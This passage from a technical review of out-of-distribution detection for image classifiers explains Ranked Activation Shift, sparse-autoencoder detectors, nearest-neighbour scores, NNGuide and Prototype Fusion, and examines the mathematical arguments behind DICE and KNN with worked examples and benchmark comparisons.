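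These rankings help if OOD images have more peaked features than ID images. Guglielmo and Masana averaged the sorted activations of ID and OOD images and found this pattern on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They found the opposite on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, where OOD images had weaker activations than ID images in the top ranks and stronger ones in the low ranks. In that case, giving a larger multiplier to images with more even activations favours OOD images.

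### What each method requires

| Method | Statistics from ID images | Class labels | Setting to tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | Average features | No | Share of weights to remove |
| ReAct | The cap c | No | Percentile for the cap |
| ASH-P, ASH-B, ASH-S | None | No | Percentile within each image |
| SCALE, logit scaling | None | No | Percentile within each image |

ASH, SCALE and logit scaling suit a user who has downloaded a trained network without its training data. Each can run on a single image and adds only the work of finding a percentile and computing a few sums. But the user must choose which percentile to use. Xu and colleagues chose theirs on OpenOOD's validation set, which includes OOD images. The best percentiles for ASH range from 65 to 95, so a value copied from another dataset may be far from the best one.

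The ratio $Q/Q_p$ also requires non-negative features. If some features are negative, the total can be near or below zero, and the ratio no longer measures evenness. *CORE* (2026) reports that ASH falls to near chance on a vision transformer for ImageNet.

### Ranked Activation Shift: one profile for every image

Guglielmo and Masana designed Ranked Activation Shift (RAS) to avoid both the percentile and the ratio. First, RAS builds a reference profile from N known images. It sorts each image's activations from largest to smallest and averages the sorted lists:

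$$\mu_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(j\text{-th largest activation of image } x_n\big), \qquad j = 1, \dots, m.$$

The largest activation may come from a different unit in each image, so $\mu_1$ describes a rank and not a unit. For a test image, let π(j) be the unit with the j-th largest activation. RAS gives that unit the reference value for its rank:

$$\tilde h_{\pi(j)}(x) = \mu_j.$$

If the profile is (3, 2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.5), RAS changes the peaked image from the example, (4, 0.6, 2, 1, 0.4), to (3, 0.8, 2, 1.2, 0.5). It lowers the largest activation, raises three smaller ones and leaves one unchanged.

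After this step, every image has the same five values in some order. The even image becomes (3, 0.5, 2, 1.2, 0.8), so both images now score 7.5 with the all-ones class. RAS discards the overall strength of the activations, which the energy score normally uses, and keeps only the ranking of the units. A real class has unequal weights, so its logit is still high if the units with the largest weights for that class rank near the top.

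In exchange, RAS reduces the overlap between the energy scores of ID and OOD images. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 4.38 to 3.12 on ID images and from 2.48 to 1.87 on OOD images, averaged over the test sets. This was enough to reduce the overlap although the difference between the two groups' average scores also shrank slightly, from 4.85 to 4.39.

RAS needs no labels, OOD images or tuned parameters. It does need ID images to build its profile, but a small sample is enough to improve on the plain energy score, and held-out images work about as well as training images. RAS can change the predicted label because it alters the relative sizes of the activations, but it rarely does. ImageNet accuracy on ResNet-50 fell only from 76.17% to 76.04%.

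In their main comparison, Guglielmo and Masana tested RAS against ReAct, DICE, ASH and SCALE on eight combinations of dataset and network, tuning the other methods on held-out OOD images. RAS had the lowest FPR95 in seven combinations and the highest AUROC in five. The paper's claim that RAS outperforms every other method in all but one case is therefore true only for FPR95. The exception was ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where RAS had an FPR95 of 40.92% and SCALE had 34.02%. The advantage of RAS is that it works reasonably well in every combination without tuning, though a tuned SCALE can be clearly better on a network that suits it.

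The FPR95 figures in this comparison come from the OpenOOD framework, so they may follow its FPR@95 convention even though the paper defines the metric the usual way. The same caution applies to the two sparse autoencoder papers discussed next, but methods can still be compared under the same convention.

Guglielmo and Masana also combined RAS with other scores. They say that it "guarantees a consistent performance improvement" with all of them, but in their results, adding RAS to ViM on ImageNet lowered AUROC from 84.29% to 82.47% and raised FPR95 from 43.04% to 45.13%. ViM combines the energy with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the directions in which ID features mostly vary.

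### Sparse autoencoders: scoring learned directions

RAS and the earlier methods edit the activations of single units, but one unit may respond to several unrelated things, such as fur and a certain shade of brown. Two papers from 2026 first translate the features into a larger set of learned directions, of which each image uses only a few. The translator is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network with an encoder E and a decoder D. The encoder turns the features h into a long list of values, and a top-k step sets all but the k largest to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild h from this sparse code z:

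$$z = \text{TopK}(E(h)), \qquad \text{training minimises } \lVert h - D(z) \rVert^2.$$

Each entry of z measures how strongly one learned direction is present. These detectors are still post-hoc because the classifier does not change, but the user has to train the autoencoder on ID features.

Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, apply a sparse autoencoder to ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that summarises each image in a vector of 768 numbers. The autoencoder expands this vector to 7,680 directions and keeps k = 128 of them per image. For each ImageNet class, they average the codes of that class's training images and call the result the class activation profile. The strongest directions in these profiles barely overlap between classes.

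OOD images turn out to borrow the directions of the class they resemble. Photographs from iNaturalist that the classifier labelled "plant pot" activated the typical plant-pot directions, though less strongly than real plant pots did, and hardly activated those of "rosehip". A detector that checks only which directions are active could therefore miss them. Oh and colleagues compare the proportions instead. They take the top 15% of directions in the profile of the predicted class, rescale both the image's values and the profile's values to sum to 1, and call the results u and v. The score is their negative Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

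$$S(x) = -\sum_j u_j \log\frac{u_j}{v_j}.$$

Suppose a profile has proportions (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). An image with (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) has a divergence of 0.006, and one with (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) has a divergence of 0.35. A threshold between these two divergences accepts the first image and rejects the second. The score depends only on the relative sizes of an image's values, because multiplying them all by the same number leaves their proportions unchanged.

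On OpenOOD's five ImageNet test sets, this detector had an average FPR95 of 40.96%, the lowest among the methods compared. RMDS, a variant of the Mahalanobis score, was second with 43.40% but had a higher AUROC, 87.60% against 87.26%. The detector's FPR95 varied widely, from 17.84% on iNaturalist to 82.41% on SSB-hard. On a different transformer, Swin-T, it came third in FPR95, with 43.99% against 41.37% for RMDS. Oh and colleagues attribute this to Swin-T's less sharply defined profiles. They chose k and the 15% share based on detection performance, which may account for part of the detector's 2.4-point lead over RMDS on the first transformer.

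Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train a separate autoencoder for each of several layers. Their method, SAID, uses four layers of ViT-B/16, with 2,048 directions each. For each layer l, it compares the image's code $z_l$ with the average code $\mu_{\hat c,l}$ of the predicted class $\hat c$ and averages the cosine similarities:

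$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} \frac{z_l \cdot \mu_{\hat c,l}}{\lVert z_l\rVert\,\lVert \mu_{\hat c,l}\rVert}.$$

A value near 1 means the image activates the same directions, in similar proportions, as its predicted class. Both detectors need class labels to compute their averages, unlike ReAct, ASH, SCALE and RAS. For 1,000 classes and four layers, SAID stores about 8.2 million numbers.

Using several layers helps because different kinds of unknown images are easier to detect at different depths. NINCO's hand-picked objects were easiest to detect in the last layer, while surface textures stood out more in earlier ones. The autoencoders account for only part of the improvement. When Karmacharya and colleagues added the extra layers to the KNN score, its AUROC rose even more than SAID's, although SAID's final results were better.

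The learned directions can also help people interpret a decision. Karmacharya and colleagues had a vision-language model describe each direction from the images that activate it most, though these descriptions are not part of the score. They then used a model to judge whether the descriptions of an image's active directions fitted that image. The descriptions fitted ID images more often than OOD images, especially in later layers, but this test used only 200 ID images and two groups of 200 OOD images.

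On ViT-B/16, SAID had the best averages over eight test sets, with an AUROC of 92.4% and an FPR95 of 26.4%. The best results among the seven other methods were 89.4% and 33.9%. Three of the eight sets contain handwritten digits, clothing and COVID images, which look nothing like ImageNet. Without them, SAID's average FPR95 is 38.8%, lower than RMDS's 43.8%. Karmacharya and colleagues also report that SAID had the best average on corrupted and redrawn pictures of known classes. They count these pictures as OOD, although they are ID under the label-based definition.

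The case for SAID on ResNet-50 is weaker. Its average AUROC over the eight sets was 89.6%, just above ViM's 89.3%, but its FPR95 was 30.5%, slightly worse than ViM's 29.3%. The comparison leaves out ReAct, ASH and SCALE. On the five OpenOOD sets, SAID's figures average to an AUROC of 84.0% and an FPR95 of 46.7%. Guglielmo and Masana used the same five sets and obtained the same average FPR95 for the plain energy score, 50.46%, so the two papers' results are comparable here. In their test, SCALE reached an AUROC of 90.42% and an FPR95 of 34.02%. It needs only a single multiplication per image and no second network to train.

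## Distance to the nearest training images

The methods so far keep at most a few statistics of the training images, such as average activations. The k-nearest-neighbour (KNN) detector from Sun and colleagues keeps the features of every training image and rejects a test image if too few of these lie close to the test image's features.

### The algorithm

1. Run each of the N training images through the network, take its penultimate features and divide them by their length: $z_n = h(x_n)/\lVert h(x_n)\rVert$. Store these vectors.
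2. Do the same with the test image to obtain $z = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$.
3. Compute the distance from z to every stored vector and sort the distances. The k-th smallest is $r_k(x)$.
4. Accept the image as ID if $-r_k(x) \ge \lambda$.

If $z_{(k)}$ is the k-th nearest stored vector, the score is

$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -r_k(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert.$$

The user should set λ on held-out ID images, because a training image is its own nearest neighbour at distance zero. The method needs no class labels beyond those used to train the network, and k is its only parameter. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this rule makes the same decisions as an estimate of the Bayes-optimal classifier.

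Dividing by the length puts all features on a sphere of radius 1. For two vectors u and v on this sphere with an angle θ between them,

$$\lVert u - v\rVert^2 = \lVert u\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2 - 2\,u\cdot v = 2 - 2\cos\theta.$$

The distance grows with the angle, so ranking training images by distance gives the same order as ranking them by angle. The distance is 0 for vectors in the same direction and 1.41 for vectors at a right angle. Rectified features have no negative entries, so they are never more than a right angle apart, and the distance between them is at most 1.41. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) computes KNN with the cosine distance, 1 − cos θ. This is half the squared Euclidean distance, so it gives the same ranking and the same AUROC.

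### Why the features need normalising

Take a constructed example with two features, two training images and k = 1. The training features are (4, 0) and (10, 1).

| | Features | Raw distance to (4, 0) | Raw distance to (10, 1) | Nearest, raw | Nearest, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID test image | (16, 1) | 12.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.04 |
| OOD image | (1, 2) | 3.6 | 9.1 | 3.6 | 0.97 |

By raw distance, the OOD image is closer to the training data than the ID image is. The ID image activates the units in nearly the same proportions as the training image (10, 1), but more strongly, which accounts for almost all of its distance. After normalisation, only the proportions count. The ID image is then 2 degrees from its nearest training image, while the OOD image is 58 degrees away.

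The example reflects a pattern in real networks. Sun and colleagues found, as earlier work had, that ID images tend to have longer feature vectors than OOD images. Long vectors can be far apart even when they point in almost the same direction, so raw distances between ID images can be large. In Sun and colleagues' tests, KNN performed far worse without normalisation.

Not every method called KNN normalises the features. *Catalyst* (2026) describes the score as the average distance to the k nearest neighbours and uses unnormalised features in its formula. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.knn* documents a detector that uses the distance to the single nearest neighbour, and its formula doesn't normalise the features either. On the two test images above, that formula would rank the OOD image as more in-distribution. Users of such code should check whether it normalises the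 features, and normalise them first if it doesn't.

### Choosing k

With k = 1, a single mislabelled or unusual training image can make an OOD image look familiar. With a larger k, an image looks familiar only if more training images are near it. Sun and colleagues chose k from ten values ranging from 1 to 5,000, using a validation procedure from earlier work.

| Known classes | k | Training images per class | k as a share of one class |
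|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 5,000 | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 500 | 40% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 1,280 | about 78% |

The nearest images are therefore a small group on CIFAR-10 but a large one on ImageNet. If all 1,000 neighbours of an ImageNet picture come from its own class, the score is the distance within which about 78% of that class lies. Suppose 300 training pictures of a class show the object from an unusual angle and form a separate cluster. A new picture from that angle is close to those 300, but its score depends on how far away the next 700 are. A large k therefore reduces the influence of stray training images, but also that of small groups of legitimate ones.

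### Storage and speed

ResNet-50's features for the 1.28 million ImageNet training images take up about 10.5 GB at four bytes per number, while DICE's masked weight matrix takes up about 8 MB. The features for CIFAR-10's training images take up only about 100 MB with the ResNet-18 that Sun and colleagues use, which produces 512 features per image.

The detector uses Faiss, a nearest-neighbour search library, to compare the test image's vector with every stored vector. This takes about 2.6 billion multiplications per image on ImageNet, more than half as many as ResNet-50 needs. The search is still fast because all the comparisons can run in parallel. Classification and detection together took 10.31 ms per image, compared with 7.04 ms when detection used MSP or the energy score.

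A random 1% of the training set takes up much less memory, about 105 MB, and the measured time was again 7.04 ms. Sun and colleagues reduce k in the same proportion, from 1,000 to 10, so that it stays the same fraction of the stored images. Detection was nearly as good as with the full set.

In the same test, the Mahalanobis score took 35.83 ms. The formula alone does not explain this time, because with one covariance matrix for all classes, a program can transform the features once and then measure ordinary distances to the 1,000 class means, which takes roughly six million multiplications. The extra time probably comes from the implementation or from added steps, such as the pixel shift in the full version from Lee and colleagues, which requires a gradient and another pass through the network. *COMBOOD* (2026) also tests both distances on penultimate features, and likewise finds the nearest-neighbour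 version faster and more accurate than the Mahalanobis version on near-OOD and far-OOD images.

### What KNN avoids by not assuming a Gaussian

The Mahalanobis score suits classes that each form a single elliptical cloud, but Sun and colleagues rejected that shape with a normality test. They add that inverting the covariance matrix, which KNN doesn't require, can be numerically unstable.

Mahalanobis distance can miss an OOD image when a class has two clusters. Suppose half of the class's training images have features near (1, 3) and the other half near (3, 1). The mean is (2, 2), where there are no training images. An OOD image with features (2, 2) has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the best possible score, whatever the covariance. After the features are normalised, this image is 0.46 from the nearest cluster, while a class member at (1.1, 3) is only 0.03 from its cluster. KNN with a small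 k can therefore reject the OOD image and accept the class member.

Part of KNN's advantage may come from normalising the features rather than from using distances to neighbours. According to *MahaVar* (2026), Müller and Hein improved the Mahalanobis detector by normalising the features first, which brings them closer to the Gaussian shape the detector assumes. Comparing KNN on normalised features with Mahalanobis on raw ones changes both the normalisation and the detector, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

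### Nearest Neighbor Guidance: combining neighbours with the energy score

Normalisation also discards the length of the feature vector, which can help identify OOD images because ID images tend to have longer vectors. For example, an image with features (1, 0.1) has the same direction as a training image with features (10, 1), so their distance after normalisation is zero, although the first vector is only a tenth as long. The energy score is still affected by length, because smaller features usually produce smaller logits.

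*Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and Teoh, 2023) gives another reason to combine the two scores. If the known classes are cats and dogs, a fox may fall into the narrow gap between them. A classifier usually gives a low confidence score there, but KNN may treat the fox as in-distribution because both groups of training images are nearby. Far from all training images, the classifier can be overconfident, but KNN detects the distance. Park and colleagues illustrate both failures on a toy problem with two classes.

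Their method, NNGuide, multiplies a classifier score by a term based on the neighbours. It keeps a bank of training images, by default a random 1% of the training set, and stores the features $h(x_i)$ and the energy score $s_i$ of each. The new score is

$$S_{\text{NNGuide}}(x) = S_{\text{energy}}(x)\cdot G(x), \qquad G(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_{(i)}\cos\!\big(h(x_{(i)}),\, h(x)\big).$$

The brackets in the index mean that the bank images are sorted by the whole product $s_i \cos(h(x_i), h(x))$, from largest to smallest. The method then averages the first k products, with k = 10 by default. A training image with a low energy score is unlikely to be selected, even if it is close to the test image. This keeps unusual training images from making OOD images look in-distribution.

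Suppose the bank holds three images with energy scores of 12, 10 and 4, and k is 2. All the numbers in the next table are made up.

| Test image | Own energy score | Cosines to the three bank images | Products | G | NNGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 11.0 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 | 10.8, 8.0, 3.8 | 9.4 | 103.4 |
| OOD | 11.5 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 | 4.8, 5.0, 2.4 | 4.9 | 56.4 |

The energy score alone ranks the OOD image higher than the in-distribution image, and NNGuide reverses the order. The third bank image is closest in angle to both test images, but its low energy score keeps it out of both averages.

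Multiplication only makes sense if the energy scores are not negative, which holds whenever the largest logit is at least zero. Under that condition, an image whose features are at right angles to the whole bank scores zero, however confident the classifier is. But G depends only on the direction of the features, not their length. Multiplying the features by ten leaves G unchanged, while the energy score grows roughly tenfold if the bias is zero and the logits are large. An OOD image with very strong activations in a familiar direction can therefore still score high.

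Park and colleagues tested NNGuide on four ImageNet networks and one CIFAR-100 network. MobileNet is a small convolutional network designed for speed, and RegNet is a large convolutional network. The figures below are FPR95 averaged over five OOD sets.

| Network | Energy | KNN | NNGuide | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40.01% | 42.73% | 27.81% | GradNorm, 28.92% |
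| MobileNet | 88.70% | 74.24% | 65.92% | Mahalanobis, 64.87% |
| ViT-B/16 | 38.44% | 54.45% | 34.20% | ViM, 35.16% |
| RegNet | 24.73% | 31.26% | 16.53% | ViM, 21.39% |
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-100) | 66.27% | 70.07% | 64.56% | KL, 66.27% |

GradNorm uses the size of a gradient as its score, and KL compares the softmax output with a uniform distribution. NNGuide outperforms both of the scores it combines in every row, but its lead over the best other method is large only on RegNet. Park and colleagues attribute the small gain on CIFAR-100 to a weaker classifier trained on low-resolution images. RegNet and the vision transformer also had an advantage because they were pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-21K collection before being trained on the thousand known classes. Their features may already distinguish many categories that count as unknown in the test.

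Most of the gain comes from weighting the neighbours. On ResNet-50, G alone had an FPR95 of 30.31%, more than 12 points lower than KNN's, even though it uses the energy scores of the bank images but not of the test image. Multiplying G by the test image's energy score lowered the FPR95 to 27.81%. Removing the weights $s_i$ from NNGuide raised it to 36.23%, and multiplying the energy score by the KNN score gave 33.53%.

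NNGuide also works on features that ReAct has clipped. On the usual four ImageNet sets with this ResNet-50, ReAct had an average FPR95 of 32.69% with the energy score and 19.72% with NNGuide. Park and colleagues compare the latter with 22.73% for ASH, a figure they took from the ASH paper. Their ResNet-50 has an ImageNet accuracy of 78.73%, while the one in the ASH paper has 76.13%, so the difference in FPR95 may be partly due to the network.

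A poor classifier score limits how much the neighbours can improve detection. Park and colleagues found that NNGuide's results closely followed those of the score it started from. NNGuide improved little on ViM, since ViM already lowers the scores of images whose features lie outside the usual directions of ID features.

### Class averages in several layers

KNN and NNGuide use only the penultimate features. The full Mahalanobis detector already combined several layers, and researchers have recently returned to the idea. *X-Mahalanobis* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mixes the features of several transformer layers before measuring the distance. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) uses an entropy criterion to pick layers that complement each other.

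Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Fusion*, replace the individual training images with one average per class and layer, which they call a prototype. A convolutional layer ℓ produces a grid of values for each of its channels. Averaging each grid gives one number per channel, and dividing the resulting vector by its length gives $z_\ell(x)$. The prototype of class c is the mean of these vectors over $N_c$ training images of that class, again scaled to length 1:

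$$\bar p_{\ell,c} = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{n:\,y_n=c} z_\ell(x_n), \qquad p_{\ell,c} = \frac{\bar p_{\ell,c}}{\lVert \bar p_{\ell,c}\rVert}.$$

For a test image, the detector finds the most similar prototype in each layer and averages these similarities over the set of layers L:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell\in L}\max_c\; z_\ell(x)^\top p_{\ell,c}.$$

Because all the vectors have length 1, the dot product of two of them is the cosine of the angle between them. If an image's highest cosines in three layers are 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96, its score is their average, 0.96. Gul and colleagues use the last three stages of the network with equal weights, which worked better than the last stage alone or three unequal weightings.

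Prototypes take up far less space than training images. In ResNet-50, the last three stages have 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, so the prototypes for 1,000 classes contain about 3.6 million numbers and take up 14 MB. The detector needs class labels to compute the averages, but 5% to 10% of the training images are enough for good results.

Averaging brings back the problem of the class with two clusters. The prototype of features near (1, 3) and (3, 1) points towards (2, 2), so the OOD image at (2, 2) gets a cosine of 1, while real members of the class get about 0.89. Further layers help only if the OOD image stands out in them. The detector also chooses the best class separately in each layer, so an image can score well by resembling a horse in one layer and a truck in the next. SAID, the sparse-autoencoder method, avoids this by comparing the image with the same predicted class in every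 layer.

The results depend strongly on the kind of unknown image. The next table compares the FPR95 of Prototype Fusion with that of MSP, the simplest baseline, on the two CIFAR datasets.

| Network | Known classes | OOD set | Prototype Fusion | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 50.27% | 46.29% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 5.92% | 19.17% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 79.84% | 77.26% |
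| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 22.31% | 83.01% |
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 45.81% | 47.06% |
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.53% | 17.71% |
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 79.15% | 62.15% |
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 17.91% | 52.74% |

Prototype Fusion is much better than MSP at detecting house numbers, but it is worse in three of four cases when the unknown images come from the other CIFAR dataset. This is probably because earlier layers respond to colour and texture, which set house numbers apart from CIFAR pictures but hardly separate the two CIFAR datasets.

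For DenseNet-100 with CIFAR-100 as the known data, Gul and colleagues report an average AUROC of 88.90% for Prototype Fusion, but their figures for the two OOD sets, 67.57% and 96.33%, average 81.95%. The averages for ViM and another competitor in the same column don't match their figures for the individual sets either. When the averages are recalculated from those figures, both competitors score higher than Prototype Fusion.

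On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Prototype Fusion had the lowest average FPR95, 43.02%, and an AUROC of 87.00%. LaREx, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, had a higher AUROC of 88.99% and an FPR95 of 45.62%. Several other baselines performed strangely on this network. The energy score's AUROC was 50.30%, about the same as chance, and ReAct's was 26.55%, so it usually ranked OOD images above ID images. On the ResNet-50 from Sun and colleagues, the energy score had an AUROC of 86.17% on four test sets with the same names. Beating energy and ReAct on this network is therefore weak evidence that a method would beat them on other ResNet-50s.

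The paper's headline gains, 4.41 points of AUROC and 13.58 points of FPR95, are over NNGuide on RegNet. ReAct did better than both NNGuide and Prototype Fusion on that network, with an FPR95 of 31.08% against 37.43% for Prototype Fusion. Gul and colleagues did not compare their method with KNN, so it is unclear from their results whether class averages in three layers detect more out-of-distribution images than individual neighbours in one.

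## What the mathematical arguments prove

The DICE, KNN and SCALE papers each give a mathematical argument for why their method works. Any such argument has to assume something about unseen images, so its value depends on how well that assumption matches real OOD images.

### DICE: pruning lowers the variance of a logit

Sun and Li take one class c and treat the contributions of the m units, $v_i = W_{ic}h_i(x)$, as random variables that differ from one OOD image to the next. The contribution of unit i has variance $\sigma_i^2$. They number the units from the lowest to the highest average contribution on ID images, so DICE drops units 1 to t and keeps the others. Leaving out the bias, which is constant and has no variance, the logit before and after pruning is

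$$f_c = \sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i, \qquad f_c^{\text{DICE}} = \sum_{i=t+1}^{m} v_i.$$

If the contributions are independent, the variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances. Subtracting one from the other gives the lemma:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f_c] - \mathrm{Var}[f_c^{\text{DICE}}] = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma_i^2 - \sum_{i=t+1}^{m}\sigma_i^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{t}\sigma_i^2.$$

Units in a real network are often correlated, and the reduction then becomes

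$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sigma_i^2 \;+\; 2\!\!\sum_{1\le i<j\le m}\!\!\mathrm{Cov}(v_i,v_j) \;-\; 2\!\!\sum_{t<i<j\le m}\!\!\mathrm{Cov}(v_i,v_j).$$

The last two terms together cover every pair with at least one dropped unit. They can be negative, so pruning can also raise the variance. For example, if two contributions each have variance 1 and their correlation is −0.9, they mostly cancel and their sum has a variance of 0.2. Dropping one raises the variance to 1.

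Sun and Li measured these terms for the "airplane" logit of the DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD images. The first two terms together came to 6.8 and the third to 2.2, so pruning lowered the variance by 4.6. This confirms a reduction for one class and one kind of OOD image. The size of the reduction relative to the original variance is unclear, because the original variance also includes the variances of the units that DICE keeps.

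They also observe that most entries of the covariance matrix are close to zero and take this as a sign of independence. But 342 units form 58,311 pairs, so an average covariance of 0.00005 would add 5.8 to the variance of the logit. The covariances among the kept units alone account for the 2.2, so these covariances are not negligible.

### Why lower variance is not enough

The derivation of the lemma never uses the order of the units. Dropping any t independent units lowers the variance by the sum of their variances, even if those units have the highest contributions. Dropping all of them lowers it to zero, and every image then gets the same logit. The lemma therefore can't explain why pruning should keep the weights with the largest contributions. The choice of weights matters, since random pruning made detection worse than no pruning in Sun and Li's tests.

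Detection depends on the gap between the average ID and OOD scores relative to the spread of the scores. Suppose the ID and OOD scores are both normally distributed, with means that differ by Δ and variances that add up to V. The AUROC is then $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt{V})$, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the following made-up example, two groups of units account for the same variance but different shares of the gap.

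| | Gap Δ | Combined variance V | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 6.0 | 16 | 93.3% |
| Drop a group that supplies 0.3 of the gap | 5.7 | 12 | 95.0% |
| Drop a group that supplies 3.0 of the gap | 3.0 | 12 | 80.7% |

The same formula shows that, when units are independent, dropping one with a small share of the variance helps if its share of the gap is less than about half its share of the variance. DICE doesn't compute either share. A weight's average contribution on ID images is a reasonable guess at how much it adds to the gap, but the gap also depends on the OOD images.

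Sun and Li therefore also measured the gap as the difference between the average largest logit on ID images and on OOD images. They used CIFAR-100 as the ID data and averaged over the usual six OOD sets.

| Sparsity parameter p | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the averages | 6.67 | 7.36 | 8.04 | 7.99 | 7.28 | 7.92 |

Every level of pruning widened the gap, by between 9% and 21%. The wider gap and the lower variance together can explain why DICE separates the two groups better on this network. But the wider gap was measured and does not follow from the lemma, so it could be absent on another network or dataset.

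Sun and Li argue that lowering each logit's variance in itself widens the gap between ID and OOD energy scores. The lemma doesn't imply this, because it concerns a logit's variance, not its mean, but lower variance could plausibly have this effect. The energy score is close to the largest logit, and the largest of many random values tends to be higher when they vary more. For 100 independent, normally distributed logits with mean zero, the largest is 5.0 on average if their standard deviation is 2, and 2.5 if it is 1. On an ID image, the true class usually has the largest logit by a wide margin, so reducing noise in the other logits hardly lowers the score. Pruning could therefore lower OOD scores more than ID scores. Real logits aren't independent, because they all depend on the same features, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

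### KNN: a limit on distance is a limit on density

Sun and colleagues justify the KNN score by relating distance to density. The normalised features lie on a sphere in m dimensions, whose surface has m − 1 dimensions. Let $p_{\text{in}}(z)$ be the density of ID features at a point z, meaning the share of ID images per unit of surface area around z. A small ball of radius r around z covers an area of about $c_b r^{m-1}$, where $c_b$ is a constant. If r is the distance $r_k$ to the k-th nearest training image, the ball contains k of the N training images. Dividing this share by the area gives the estimate

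$$\hat p_{\text{in}}(z) = \frac{k/N}{c_b\, r_k(z)^{m-1}} = \frac{k}{c_b N\, r_k(z)^{m-1}}.$$

The estimate falls as $r_k$ grows, so accepting images with a small distance is the same as accepting images with a high estimated density.

To compare this with the best possible decision, we also need a density for OOD images. Sun and colleagues assume that OOD images are equally likely to appear anywhere the ID density is low and never appear where it is high:

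$$p_{\text{out}}(z) = \begin{cases} c_0 & \text{if } p_{\text{in}}(z) < c_1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a fraction ε of the test images is OOD, Bayes' rule gives the estimated probability that an image with features z is ID:

$$\hat P(\text{ID}\mid z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat p_{\text{in}}(z)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat p_{\text{in}}(z) + \varepsilon\,\hat p_{\text{out}}(z)}.$$

A Bayesian classifier accepts the image if this probability is at least some value β. Theorem 6.1 in the paper states that KNN makes exactly the same decisions if the cut-off in the OOD model and the distance threshold are

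$$\hat c_1 = \frac{\beta\,\varepsilon\,\hat c_0}{(1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon)}, \qquad \lambda = -\left(\frac{k}{c_b N\,\hat c_1}\right)^{\frac{1}{m-1}}.$$

The proof has two cases. Where the estimated ID density is at least $\hat c_1$, the model sets the OOD density to zero, so the probability of ID is 1 and the classifier accepts the image. Where the ID density is lower, the OOD density is $\hat c_0$. With that OOD density, Bayes' rule gives an ID probability of exactly β at $\hat p_{\text{in}} = \hat c_1$, so any lower ID density gives a probability below β and the classifier rejects the image. The classifier therefore accepts an image exactly when $\hat p_{\text{in}}(z) \ge \hat c_1$. Solving this inequality for $r_k$ gives the threshold λ.

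For example, if ε = 0.1 and β = 0.5, $\hat c_1$ is one ninth of $\hat c_0$. In practice, nobody knows ε or $\hat c_0$, but for any λ that the user chooses using ID images, some value of β makes the theorem true.

The equivalence follows from assuming that the OOD density $p_{\text{out}}$ is constant. The probability that an image is ID then depends only on the ID density, so the best rule is to accept images whose ID density is above some threshold. The proof works just as well with any other density estimate, including a Gaussian one, so it is no reason to prefer KNN to a Gaussian method unless nearest neighbours estimate the density better.

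If the OOD density varies, the best decision depends on the ratio of the ID density to the OOD density. Suppose the known classes are cats and dogs, and half of the test images are OOD. In the region where foxes lie, the ID density is 2 and the OOD density is 10. In a region of cats photographed from an unusual angle, the densities are 1 and 0.1. The probability of ID is 17% in the first region and 91% in the second, but a detector that uses only the ID density rates the first as more likely to be ID. Near-OOD images are likely to cause this problem because they cluster close to the known classes.

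The assumption of uniform OOD features is also unrealistic for networks with rectified features, whose normalised features have no negative coordinates. With 512 features, only a fraction $2^{-512}$ of the sphere's surface meets this condition, so the model puts almost all OOD images where no image can lie. Limiting the model to the reachable part of the sphere would solve this without changing the proof, but OOD images would still have to be spread evenly over that part. Sun and colleagues present the theorem as a complement to their experiments, since it covers OOD images in general and a test can use only a few datasets.

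### How accurate is the density estimate?

Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation*, give a bound on the error of the nearest-neighbour estimate. For a density f in d dimensions, the average total error is at most a constant times the sum of two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\int |\hat f(x) - f(x)|\,dx \;\lesssim\; \left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{\frac{1}{d}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

The first term is a bias, because the estimate averages the density over a ball around x and the density may vary within that ball. The second is random error, because the estimate depends on only k neighbours. The bound requires the density to lie between two positive limits on a bounded region and to change at a limited rate. It also requires the region's boundary to be of limited size.

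Sun and colleagues use this result with d = m − 1. Zhao and Lai prove only that the error is at most proportional to the sum of the two terms, but Sun and colleagues write the rate with a little-o, which would mean that the error shrinks faster than the sum.

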